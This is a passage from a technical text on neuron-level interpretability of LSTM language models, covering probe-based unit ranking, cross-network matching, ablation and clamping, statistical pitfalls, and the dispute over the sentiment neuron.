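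The choice of penalty can change whether a ranking suggests a local or a distributed code. Suppose ten units carry near-copies of a feature. An L1 probe may give one of them a weight of 4 and the others zero, which makes the code look local. An L2 probe gives each about 0.4, so all ten rank below a less informative unit that has no copies and a weight of 0.6. Researchers found the sentiment unit, probably the best-known single unit in an LSTM, with an L1 probe. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected to find both dedicated units and groups of units.

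The strength of the penalties is a compromise. For English parts of speech, the probe's accuracy was 94.0 per cent with no penalty and 93.4 per cent with both λs at 0.00001, the setting that Dalvi and colleagues used throughout. Raising λ1 alone to 0.001 would have cut accuracy to 82.8 per cent, and the weights of such a poor probe are weak evidence about the network.

Dalvi and colleagues rank the units for one label by absolute weight. They call a unit salient if it is among the top units that together hold 25 per cent of the total absolute weight. For example, only the first unit is salient when the weights are 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, while five units are salient when there are 20 equal weights. To rank units over a whole set of labels, they collect the top units for every label at a small percentage, then raise the percentage step by step and add the new units to the end of the list.

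Weights are comparable only if the units have similar ranges. A unit that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that varies between −1 and 1 to have the same effect on the probe, and that larger weight incurs larger penalties. Sajjad and colleagues report a suggestion to fix this by rescaling every unit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training the probe.

#### Which word classes are concentrated

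In the translation systems, nouns, verbs and adjectives each had several dozen salient units. The full stop at the end of a sentence, adverbs such as "where" and "when", and German postpositions each had fewer than ten, and names of months had only a couple. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the network uses many units for open classes, which keep gaining new words, and few for closed classes, which have a small, fixed set of words.

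Some of the top units are easy to interpret. One has a large positive value at present-tense verbs like "supports" and a large negative value at past-tense ones. Of the ten words that most activate another unit, nine are months and the tenth is "presidential".

The contrast between open and closed classes may partly reflect how varied the classes are. A probe can recognise twelve month names from a few units that respond to those words, but it may need many units to cover thousands of nouns, whether or not the network has anything that corresponds to "noun". The number of salient units for nouns doesn't distinguish a distributed code for the whole class from a collection of narrower codes for types of noun.

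Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found a similar pattern in ELMo, a language model built from bidirectional LSTMs, and in three transformers. Interjections needed few units and plural proper nouns needed many. They also automated the choice of λ1 and λ2 with a formula whose score rises with the accuracy gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked units and falls with any accuracy lost to the penalties.

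In ELMo, a probe retrained on the top 368 of 3,072 units labelled parts of speech with 96.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.5 per cent using all the units. Labelling grammatical "supertags", which describe how a word combines with its neighbours, required 1,014 units. Durrani and colleagues chose these counts by allowing accuracy to fall by half a percentage point. When they allowed two points, 153 units were enough for parts of speech.

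#### Checking the ranking

Dalvi and colleagues tested their rankings by setting all but a tenth of the units to zero without retraining the probe. For English parts of speech in the translation system, accuracy was 69.8 per cent with the top tenth and 15.8 per cent with the bottom tenth. When the probe was retrained, the gap was much smaller, with accuracies of 89.1 and 80.6 per cent. So the ranking identifies the units that the original probe relies on, but the bottom tenth (200 units) still holds most of the information.

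A random set of units is a useful third comparison. In ELMo, the top fifth of the units scored 83.0 per cent on parts of speech, and a random fifth scored 30.8 per cent. On labels of word meaning, the top fifth scored 81.2 per cent and a random fifth scored 75.8 per cent, so the ranking was only slightly better than choosing units at random for those labels.

Antverg and Belinkov also point out that a high score may come from a good ranking or from a good probe. They tested two types of probe with several rankings of transformer neurons, including random and reversed ones, on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half, every ranking did better than random order, as it should. In the rest, one type of probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other type did with its own best ranking. Rankings should therefore be compared using the same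 probe.

### Matching units across training runs

Probes can only find features for which someone has labels. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked units without labels in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They reasoned that if a unit matters for translation, separately trained networks should develop something similar.

The researchers trained 18 LSTM networks on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three networks per language, each trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences. The other three were auto-encoders, which reproduce the English input. They analyzed the 500 units in the top layer of each encoder.

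Unit numbers can't be used to match units across networks. Swapping units 17 and 300, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. A layer of 500 units has more than 10^1,000 such equivalent orderings, and any unit's sign can also be flipped with matching changes to its weights. Because training starts from random weights, the role each unit ends up with is arbitrary, so unit 464 in one network has no special relationship with unit 464 in another, even if both networks learned the same things.

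Bau and colleagues therefore match units by their behaviour. They run the networks on the same text and compute the correlation ρ between each unit i of network m and each unit j of another network m′:

```
MaxCorr(i, m) = max over m′ ≠ m and all j of |ρ|
MinCorr(i, m) = min over m′ ≠ m of ( max over j of |ρ| )
```

A unit's MaxCorr is high if it has a close counterpart in at least one other network, while its MinCorr is high only if it has one in all of them. Suppose unit A's best matches in three other networks have correlations of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.35, and unit B's have 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75. MaxCorr ranks A first (0.95 against 0.80), while MinCorr ranks B first (0.75 against 0.35). Both scores use the absolute value of the correlation, so a counterpart with the opposite sign still counts.

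Another network may spread a unit's information across several units, none of which matches it closely. Bau and colleagues therefore use linear regression to predict each unit from all the units of another network, and rank units by how small the error is. An analyst should rescale the units first, because otherwise a unit that hardly varies gets a small error.

The fourth method, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), ranks directions, which are weighted combinations of units, rather than individual units. It uses PCA to reduce each network's states to the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variance, then finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose values correlate as strongly as possible.

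#### Removing the top units

To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues set units to zero at every source word before the rest of the system produced the translation. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. In an English–Spanish network, removing the top 10 per cent of units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points under the three rankings of single units, while removing the bottom 10 per cent lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Removing the top five SVCCA directions, 1 per cent of the total, lowered it by 15 points.

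Dalvi and colleagues, who used a similar cross-model ranking, have some evidence that zeroing shared units does not disturb the network more simply because those units are more active. They also ranked units within a single network by variance and by distance from the mean. The top 50 units from these rankings overlapped by less than 10 per cent with the top 50 from the cross-model ranking, and removing them did less damage.

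They also removed the units that their probe ranked highest for parts of speech and word meaning. This hurt translation less than removing the top cross-model units, but more than removing the bottom ones. Units that track linguistic labels are therefore not necessarily the most important ones for the network's task.

#### What the top units track

A cross-model ranking does not show what a unit responds to, so Bau and colleagues went back to labels. They computed how much of each unit's variance the word's position in the sentence explained, and how much the identity of the current word explained. Counting the cases above 50 per cent among the top ten of each ranking, in one English–Spanish network, gives:

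| Ranking | Mostly position | Mostly current word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 |
| MinCorr | 8 | 2 |
| Regression | 3 | 7 |
| SVCCA (directions) | 1 | 9 |

Position explained 92 per cent of the variance of unit 464, which came first or second in all three rankings of single units. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is simple enough for a few units to carry, while information about the current word is often spread over many. This would explain why methods that combine several units find more information about the current word.

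They also looked for units that detect whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. In 13 of the 15 translation networks, the best unit had an F1 score between 0.54 and 0.76, and the second-best unit was usually far behind. In the network with the highest score, the two scores were 0.76 and 0.38. The other two networks, one French and one Arabic, had no dedicated unit, and their best scores were 0.38 or lower. MaxCorr ranked the best unit between 4th and 37th out of 500 in the 13 networks, and below 100th in the other two.

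A tense unit in an English–Arabic network was positive at present-tense verbs and negative at past-tense ones, with an F1 of 0.56. It handled the irregular past tense "held" correctly but was also weakly positive at plural nouns such as "videos", perhaps because of the final "s". Its best counterparts in the French networks had correlations with it of −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48. The strongest correlation in the auto-encoders was only −0.33, which makes sense because a network can copy English without identifying verb tense.

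Searching without labels can find features nobody would have thought to label. For example, one highly ranked unit responded to numbers only at the beginning of a sentence, where they usually introduce list items.

#### Changing translations through single units

Bau and colleagues then tried to control the English–Spanish translations. They changed the values of selected units at the relevant source words, using the units' average values under the two labels to decide by how much. They counted a change as successful if an automatic tagger found the desired property in the corresponding translated word.

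| Change | Units modified | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Modifying more units did not improve the results for gender. Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender are more distributed than tense. The tense results are good evidence that the network uses the modified unit, since changing one of 500 activations at a word changed the tense of most past-tense verbs and lowered BLEU by about 2 points. But the success count covers only the corresponding word in the translation. When they pushed a number unit's activation too far, "the interested parties" became "Gran útil", which is singular, as intended, but otherwise nonsense.

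### The best of many units looks good by chance

The correlation between two unrelated signals is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample. For independent, normally distributed values, *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the distribution of the squared correlation over n samples as Beta(1/2, (n − 2)/2). With 100 samples, an unrelated unit typically has a correlation of about 0.1 or −0.1 with the feature.

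An analyst who reports the best of 1,300 units is reporting the maximum of 1,300 such values. If the units are independent of one another and none is related to the feature, the Beta formula implies that this maximum is typically around 0.35. A correlation of 0.35 would have a p-value of about 0.0004 if the analyst had tested only that unit, so it looks like strong evidence even though a search this large is expected to produce it by chance.

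Adding samples lowers the typical maximum much more than shrinking the network does. For 1,300 units, it falls to 0.11 with 1,000 independent samples and 0.035 with 10,000. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) compares 800 and 6,400 unrelated variables on 60 samples, and by the same formula the typical maximum rises only from about 0.42 to 0.48. The problem gets worse when the analyst searches for the best combination of units instead of the best single unit, a case that *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) works out. An extreme case is a linear probe with 1,300 weights, which can usually fit any labels on 100 samples perfectly.

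The simplest remedy is to score the chosen unit on data held out from the search, where a chance score of 0.35 will fall to near zero. Another is to shuffle the labels and repeat the search several hundred times, recording the best score each time. The best score with the real labels should be higher than nearly all of these. Shuffling the labels for the winning unit alone is not enough, because that doesn't account for having picked the best of many units.

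#### Neighbouring steps are not independent

When a feature and a unit both change slowly, ten thousand characters provide fewer than ten thousand independent samples. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) demonstrated this problem in neuroscience in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*. They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, then tested whether each one tracked the estimated value of either of two actions in an unrelated learning experiment. The standard test wrongly classified 42 per cent of them as tracking exactly one of the values. When firing was independent from trial to trial, the test misclassified slightly under 10 per cent, as expected from two tests at the 5 per cent level.

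LSTM units seem especially exposed to this error. Karpathy and colleagues found some that are near-perfect integrators, and if the values written to such a unit are unrelated to the feature, the unit's cell value drifts much like those simulated neurons.

A standard approximation treats n steps as equivalent to about n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab) independent samples, where a is the correlation between neighbouring steps for the unit and b is the same correlation for the feature. It assumes that both correlations fall by a constant factor with each extra step of distance. A unit with a constant forget gate of 0.99 and random writes has a = 0.99, and a feature that switches on or off about every 200 characters has b = 0.99. Ten thousand characters are then equivalent to only about 100 independent samples, and the best of 1,300 unrelated units will again reach about 0.35.

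Ordinary shuffling makes a slow feature fast, so it underestimates how large chance correlations can be. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein instead compared each neuron with behaviour from other sessions. Using a test of this kind, they found no clear action-value neurons in recordings where earlier analyses had reported them. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* argues that such neurons exist but accepts that slow changes in both signals make them hard to demonstrate. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* takes a similar approach, using artificial sessions generated from the same process that produced the real ones.

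For an LSTM, the equivalent is to pair the states from one document with the labels from another. This keeps the slow changes in both but removes any real connection between them. The held-out data should also consist of whole documents. If the analyst splits the data at random by character, almost every test character has close neighbours in the data used to choose the unit.

#### Position in the sentence mimics other features

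Many features change systematically over a sentence, so a unit that only tracks position will appear to track them. If a unit correlates with position at 0.95 and a feature correlates with position at 0.6, the unit will correlate with the feature at about 0.57 even if it doesn't respond to the feature. Held-out data won't reveal this, because the pattern is just as strong there. Position units were among the most prominent in the translation networks.

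Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for units that track syntactic depth, the number of grammatical phrases still open at a word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth generally increases with a word's position in the sentence. To separate the two, they generated sentences of 2 to 25 words and sampled words so that every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8 was about equally common. The final dataset had 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences.

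An L2-penalized regression on all 1,300 units still explained 85 per cent of the variance in depth on held-out data, so position can't account for the result. Adding word frequency made almost no difference. A few units had unusually large weights, but Lakretz and colleagues note that weights are hard to interpret when units are correlated, and they checked those units by ablation.

Balanced sampling works only if the analyst has thought of the confounding property. For ordinary text, obvious candidates are position, word frequency, word identity and distance from the last punctuation mark. If there isn't enough data to balance them all, the analyst can compare the unit's activation with the feature among words at the same position.

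### When the probe learns the task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used ELMo to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part-of-speech tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

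| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes' real accuracies are almost the same, so real accuracy alone is no reason to prefer one. But the large probe could have reached a similar score largely by memorising. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not reliably help.

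A control task tests whether a probe can score well by memorising, whereas shuffled labels test whether its score could be due to luck. If an analyst shuffles tags separately for each occurrence of a word, even the large probe would fail on new text, because nothing it memorised would carry over.

Using fewer units also limits memorisation. In Durrani and colleagues' study of ELMo, selectivity rose from 19.8 with all 3,072 units to 38.5 with the best 368, while accuracy on the real task hardly changed. A cut-off on a single unit can memorise very little, so chance and confounding are greater risks than memorisation.

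*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a lookup table with no trained weights solves them almost perfectly for words it has already seen, so they may be too trivial to resemble real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed network had random weights instead of trained ones. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the states reveal word identity, and low selectivity is not due only to the probe. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive rather than as evidence that the feature is absent.

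A table of the most common tag for each word gave the correct English part of speech 91.6 per cent of the time in Dalvi and colleagues' data, while the probe on the translation system was correct 93.5 per cent of the time. The table beat the probe in two of their twelve comparisons. Testing on words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, would be more informative because word identity alone can't give the answer.

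### Units in the layer after the LSTM

Some studies of "LSTM neurons" rank units outside the LSTM. In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) trained an LSTM to sort news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They analysed the 64 units of the dense layer between the LSTM and the output. For each unit, they collected the articles for which its value exceeded 80 per cent of its maximum, extracted distinctive words, and turned these into labels such as "software, code, internet".

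They then tested the labels on new sentences written by GPT-4, ten with the concept and ten without it for each unit. Of the 53 units they could test, 31 passed by responding strongly to at least 80 per cent of the sentences with the concept. Only 25 of those 31 passed again on a second set of sentences, which shows why the test needs to be repeated on fresh data.

A Mann–Whitney test, which is based on the same pairwise comparisons as AUC, gave a p-value below 0.05 for 23 of the 25 units. These statistics need some caution because many of them contradict the reported percentages. Twenty units have the most extreme z-score possible with ten sentences on each side, which requires every sentence with the concept to have a higher value than every sentence without it. But for many of these units, the percentages put some sentences with the concept below the activation threshold and some without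 it above.

Most of the labels closely follow the four topics. For example, several units share the label "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad". This is unsurprising in a layer just before the output, because training adjusts that layer specifically to separate the topics.

Das and colleagues did not record the LSTM's cell values, hidden values or gates. A dense unit takes a weighted sum of the LSTM's outputs, so one that cleanly tracks "software" could draw on one LSTM unit or on all of them. A dense unit also has only one value per article, which can't show which word set it or how the network retained the information until the end.

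## The sentiment unit and the dispute over it

The sentiment unit tracks whether a review is positive or negative. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported that a classifier using this unit alone was almost as accurate on film reviews as one using the network's entire state. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted the unit from the same network's recorded states and found that a classifier did about as well without it. Both results can be right, because the rest of the state can also carry the sentiment information found in the unit.

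### A unit in a model of Amazon reviews

Radford and colleagues trained a single-layer network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always the next character. Training took about a month on four GPUs and used no sentiment labels.

The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant that Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*. In a standard LSTM, each gate adds a contribution from the current input to one from the previous hidden state. The multiplicative version first multiplies the two together, element by element, to make an intermediate vector m:

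```
m_t = (W_mx x_t) × (W_mh h_(t−1))
f   = σ(w_f · x_t + r_f · m_t + b_f)
```

The other gates and the candidate value also take m_t in place of h_(t−1). Each byte has its own set of multipliers for the previous state. Suppose one entry of W_mh h_(t−1) is 0.4, and its multiplier is 3 for a full stop and 0.1 for the letter "e". The matching entry of m_t is then 1.2 at a full stop and 0.04 at an "e", so the same previous state can affect the gates strongly at one character and hardly at all at another.

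This design adds a fifth square matrix of recurrent weights to the usual four. The equations for c_t and h_t stay the same, so an analyst can record the units in the usual way. Radford and colleagues chose the design because it learned faster than a standard LSTM in their trials.

To classify a review, the researchers ran the network over it from a state of zeros and took tanh(c) for every unit after the last byte. They used these values to train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on labelled reviews. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they noticed that the regression used surprisingly few units, and on closer inspection found a single unit that was highly predictive of sentiment.

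On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, the unit's final values formed two clearly separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that the network keeps almost all its sentiment information in this one unit.

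The unit's value shifts sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", but it doesn't respond only to individual words. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", OpenAI describes a negative shift after "lost" and a larger one at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment.

Chada (2017), in *Sentiment Neuron*, tested the released network on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Calling a review positive whenever the unit's value was above zero gave 93.67 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.86 per cent for a regression on all the units. He describes the first figure as needing no training. Applying the unit took no labels, but he had found it with a regression on labelled Yelp reviews.

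Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network generated text. At 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money, but some of these contained praise, and one began "Great little item." They suggest the praise may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

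### Classifying reviews without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest used the released weights and trained classifiers on different subsets of the units. Besides IMDB, they used three sets of short texts: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and MR, which both contain film reviews, and CR, which contains customer reviews of products. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
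| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Donnelly and Roegiest divided the data into training and test sets themselves, so their IMDB scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. In the table, deleting the unit changes accuracy by less than 0.7 points on every dataset. They suggest that the unit may even hinder classification on SST, but deleting it raises accuracy there by 0.11 points, which is about two sentences.

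They also deleted each of the 4,096 units in turn, retraining the classifier each time. The best result on SST was 92.15 per cent, after deleting a unit that on its own predicted sentiment barely better than chance. That is about seven more sentences classified correctly, and since it is the best of 4,096 attempts, the gain could easily be luck.

In their most surprising result, most classifiers trained on 100 randomly chosen units beat the sentiment unit on SST. They trained 1,000 of these classifiers, each on a new random set. Only about 24 of the sets would be expected to include the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain the result.

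A hundred weak units can together match one strong unit if their errors are independent. Suppose a unit's values follow a bell curve for each class of review, with the two averages 2.4 standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is then right 88.5 per cent of the time, which is the sentiment unit's score on SST. Adding up 100 independent units multiplies their separation by 10, the square root of 100, so units with a separation of 0.24 would do as well, although each alone would be right just 55 per cent of the time. Real units share some of their errors, so each would have to be better than this, but none would have to be accurate enough on its own to look like a sentiment unit.

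### Sufficient, necessary and redundant units

A unit is sufficient for a task if the task can be done with that unit alone, and necessary if the task can't be done without it. It is redundant if other units provide the same information. These terms only make sense once the analyst specifies what uses the unit's activation, which might be a new classifier or the rest of the network.

The sentiment unit is nearly sufficient for a new classifier on IMDB, less so on SST, and not necessary on either. When two units carry a feature only in their sum, both are necessary for reading it perfectly and neither is sufficient. A small group of units can also carry a feature redundantly. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that in Italian language models, removing any single unit left performance on a grammatical task above chance,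 but removing three of the 1,300 units brought it close to chance.

The small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 per cent shows that the other units add little to the sentiment unit, either because they hold no sentiment information or because they hold mostly the same information. The deletion results clearly favour the second explanation, and the two papers conflict on this point. The claim that almost all the sentiment information is in one unit is wrong if it means that the other units hold little of it.

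Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the unit does not contain "all or most" of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment. They are right about "all", but whether it contains "most" depends on the measure. On IMDB, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, the unit alone keeps 98 per cent of the full set's above-chance accuracy, and the other units alone keep 99 per cent. The two overlap almost completely, so it makes little sense to ask which has most of the information. On SST, the unit alone makes 39 per cent more errors than the full set, so the other units add information there.

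The other main claims are compatible. Donnelly and Roegiest also found one unit with an unusually large classifier weight, both in the released network and in one they trained. They did not repeat the clamping experiment, and their results don't contradict it. Clamping shows that changing a unit can influence the output, which can be true even if a hundred other units carry the same feature.

#### Deleting a recording and changing the network

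Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit from the classifier's input after the language model had processed the text. The language model still used the unit at every step. Each unit's hidden value feeds into the other units at the next step, so the other units may have obtained their sentiment information from the deleted unit.

Imagine two networks in which units A and B both end at 1 after a positive review and −1 after a negative one. In the first network, B copies A. In the second, B works out the sentiment from the text independently. The recordings are identical, but two kinds of removal give different results if half the reviews are positive:

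| Test | B copies A | B is independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete A from the recordings and train a classifier on B | 100% | 100% |
| Hold A at zero while the network reads, then train a classifier on B | 50% | 100% |

Neither paper reports the second test for the sentiment unit. An analyst could hold the unit's cell value at its average throughout each review, record the other units, and train a new classifier on them. The analyst could also measure how much worse the network becomes at predicting the next byte, to see whether its original task depends on the unit.

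Researchers have run similar tests on transformers, usually by removing a direction from the model as it runs. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing sentiment directions at every word and every layer reduced accuracy on a sentiment task to 62 per cent. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1 per cent.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found a much larger gap between how well sentiment could be read from two small Qwen models and how much the models relied on the directions used to read it. A probe given only eight emotion directions classified the sentiment of tweets with 88.7 and 90.7 per cent accuracy. Removing those directions from the models lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random directions, when the changes were matched in size. On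 SST, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models, which was not statistically significant. The matching is worth copying for an LSTM, since removing a unit with large values may do more damage simply because the change is larger.

What is measured after the removal also matters. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removes the direction while the model runs, but measures the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on the intact model's states. A drop in that accuracy shows that the classifier relied on the direction, not that the model did, and a retrained classifier might recover much of the lost accuracy.

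### How much clamping changes the text

The original clamping experiment presented samples but no success rate. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured one in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, using a network of the same type and size. They gave the network 1,000 real reviews from each of two datasets, generated 20 new reviews from each real review, and used a separate classifier to check whether the sentiment matched the original.

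| Network | Amazon | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclamped | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Sentiment unit clamped to match the original | 70.7% | 70.1% |

Clamping helped on Amazon reviews but made no clear difference on Yelp, where the two rates are within about one standard error of each other. The network first read a review with the desired sentiment in both conditions, so the comparison measures only the added effect of clamping. About 30 per cent of the clamped reviews had the wrong sentiment, so clamping the unit does not reliably control sentiment.

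A hidden value is the product of a gate and a tanh, both strictly below 1 in size, so it never reaches 1 or −1 in normal operation. Holding it at either value for every byte is therefore more extreme than anything that occurs on real text. Values recorded on positive and negative reviews would better show the unit's usual influence.

Clamping other units for comparison would also help. Chada fixed unit 801 at −1, and the network generated "This is the greatest movie ever!" He thought this unit might also be related to sentiment. One sample is very little evidence, especially from a network trained mostly on positive reviews. Clamping a few dozen random units and classifying thousands of samples would show how unusual the sentiment unit's effect is.

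### The last state and the average state

All the classifiers in the deletion experiments used the state after the last byte. Donnelly and Roegiest compared this with averaging each unit's cell value over the whole text. They then added words such as "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of the test texts, keeping the original labels. Accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Text | Last state | Average state | Both together |
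| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST, unchanged | 91.76 | 88.03 | 91.76 |
| SST, one positive word added | 52.17 | 89.13 | 53.93 |
| SST, one negative word added | 72.16 | 89.02 | 73.31 |
| IMDB, unchanged | 92.28 | 92.82 | 93.86 |
| IMDB, ten positive words added | 50.30 | 89.73 | 61.25 |
| IMDB, ten negative words added | 53.17 | 92.68 | 81.29 |

With one positive word added, the last-state classifier is close to chance on SST, as it would be if it called nearly every sentence positive. The average is much more stable because the extra word takes up only a few steps. Suppose a unit stays at −0.6 for the 100 characters of a negative sentence, then at 0.8 for the ten characters of a space and "Wonderful". Its last value is 0.8, but its average is about −0.47.

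Adding a single word hardly affected results on the IMDB reviews, where last-state accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. Donnelly and Roegiest point out that these reviews are about ten times as long. But length alone doesn't explain why the added word had so little effect, because the last state is not an average. Perhaps cell values build up over a long review. A word that adds 1.5 would make a cell at −1 positive, but a cell at −3 would stay negative.

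These classifiers used every unit, so the experiment shows a weakness of the last state as a summary, not of the sentiment unit in particular. The weakness isn't necessarily a fault in the language model either, because the sentence after "Terrible" is more likely to be a complaint, and a text predictor's state should reflect that. Radford and colleagues had themselves described the unit as an estimate of local sentiment and suspected that the network focused on the last few sentences of long documents.

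However, the average was 3.7 points worse than the last state on unchanged SST sentences, perhaps because the texts are too short for it to settle. It also makes the unit less dominant, since a classifier trained on averages gives substantial weights to more units. An analyst who reports that one unit stands out should therefore check whether it still does with the other summary.

### Replications and attempts with other features

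Sentiment units have appeared in several separately trained networks. The results on SST were:

| Network | Type and size | All units | Best unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights, tested by Donnelly and Roegiest | Multiplicative, 4,096 units | 91.8% | 88.5% |
| NVIDIA's code release, *sentiment discovery* | Multiplicative, 4,096 units | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| Master's project by Carvalho | Standard, 2,048 units | 84.8% | 80% |

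The standard LSTM's result shows that a sentiment unit doesn't require the multiplicative design. In all three cases the best unit is 3 to 5 points behind the full set of units, a larger gap than the 0.58 points that made the unit famous. The regression on all of NVIDIA's units used 107 of them. The sentiment unit's number and sign vary between training runs, as expected from the symmetry of the equations. It is unit 2388 in the original network and unit 981 in Carvalho's, and in Carvalho's network positive values indicate negative reviews.

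Other replications don't provide evidence about the sentiment unit itself. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, cut the training time to four hours with 128 GPUs and reached 93.8 per cent on SST with 8,192 units, but they tested the units only together.

Denk (2018), in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, varied the amount of training text and found a sentiment unit in a network trained on 20 million reviews but not in one trained on 200,000. This is consistent with Radford and colleagues' explanation that sentiment gets a clear representation because it helps to predict the text of reviews. They also mention the LSTM's separate gates as a possible reason for a local code, but neither explanation accounts for why so many other units also carry information about sentiment.

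Denk then tried the same method on spam emails and on happy and sad song lyrics. In preliminary tests with a different implementation, the best spam unit reached 87 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for all units, but results in the main experiments were lopsided. For lyrics, the best unit reached 61 per cent and all units 62 per cent. Despite the small gap, Denk concluded that no mood unit had emerged. All the units together barely beat guessing, so a single unit that nearly matches them isn't evidence of a local code.

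Ferreira and Whitehead (2019), in *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment*, trained a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units on piano arrangements of video game music. An L1 probe for positive and negative sentiment used 161 units, so they could not steer the music by clamping one. Listeners agreed that the pieces meant to be positive sounded positive, but found the negative ones ambiguous. The training data was far smaller than the Amazon reviews, and musical sentiment may be harder to isolate. The result doesn't show which of these differences kept a single dominant unit from forming.

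## Tracing a unit's value back to the inputs

Suppose a sentiment unit has a value of −0.6 at the end of a review. One harsh word may have produced that value, or a dozen mild ones, and the final value doesn't show which. To find out, an analyst has to divide the value among the words that led to it. This is easier in an LSTM than in most networks, because an LSTM updates its cell state mainly by addition.

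### The cell value as a sum

The update is c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t. Substituting the same equation for c_(t−1), then for c_(t−2) and so on, gives the following sum for a cell that starts at zero:

```
c_T = Σ_t (f_(t+1) × f_(t+2) × … × f_T) × i_t × g_t
```

Each step writes i × g into the cell, and every later forget gate shrinks what it wrote. Suppose a unit's forget gate is 0.9 at the second of three words and 0.95 at the third:

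| Word | Written (i × g) | Later forget gates | Share of the final value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.684 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.0475 |
| 3 | 0.54 | none | 0.54 |

The shares add up to 1.1765. Running the update step by step gives cell values of 0.8, 0.67 and 1.1765, so the final value matches the sum. The split into shares is exact and requires only the recorded gates and candidate values.

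How long a write lasts depends on the product of the forget gates at later steps. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 10 per cent of a write remains after 230 steps, and with 0.999 about 79 per cent remains. The quotation cell that Karpathy and colleagues found held its value for about 230 characters, so either its forget gate stayed close to 0.999 or the network kept adding to the value. If the cell simply held its value, the opening quotation mark's share would be nearly all of it, whereas if the network kept adding to it, much of the value would come from later characters.

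Because the gate values multiply across steps, a single nearly closed gate removes most of a write, even if the gate is open at hundreds of other steps. For example, after 229 steps at 0.999 and one step at 0.05, only 4 per cent of the write is left.

### What the sum leaves out

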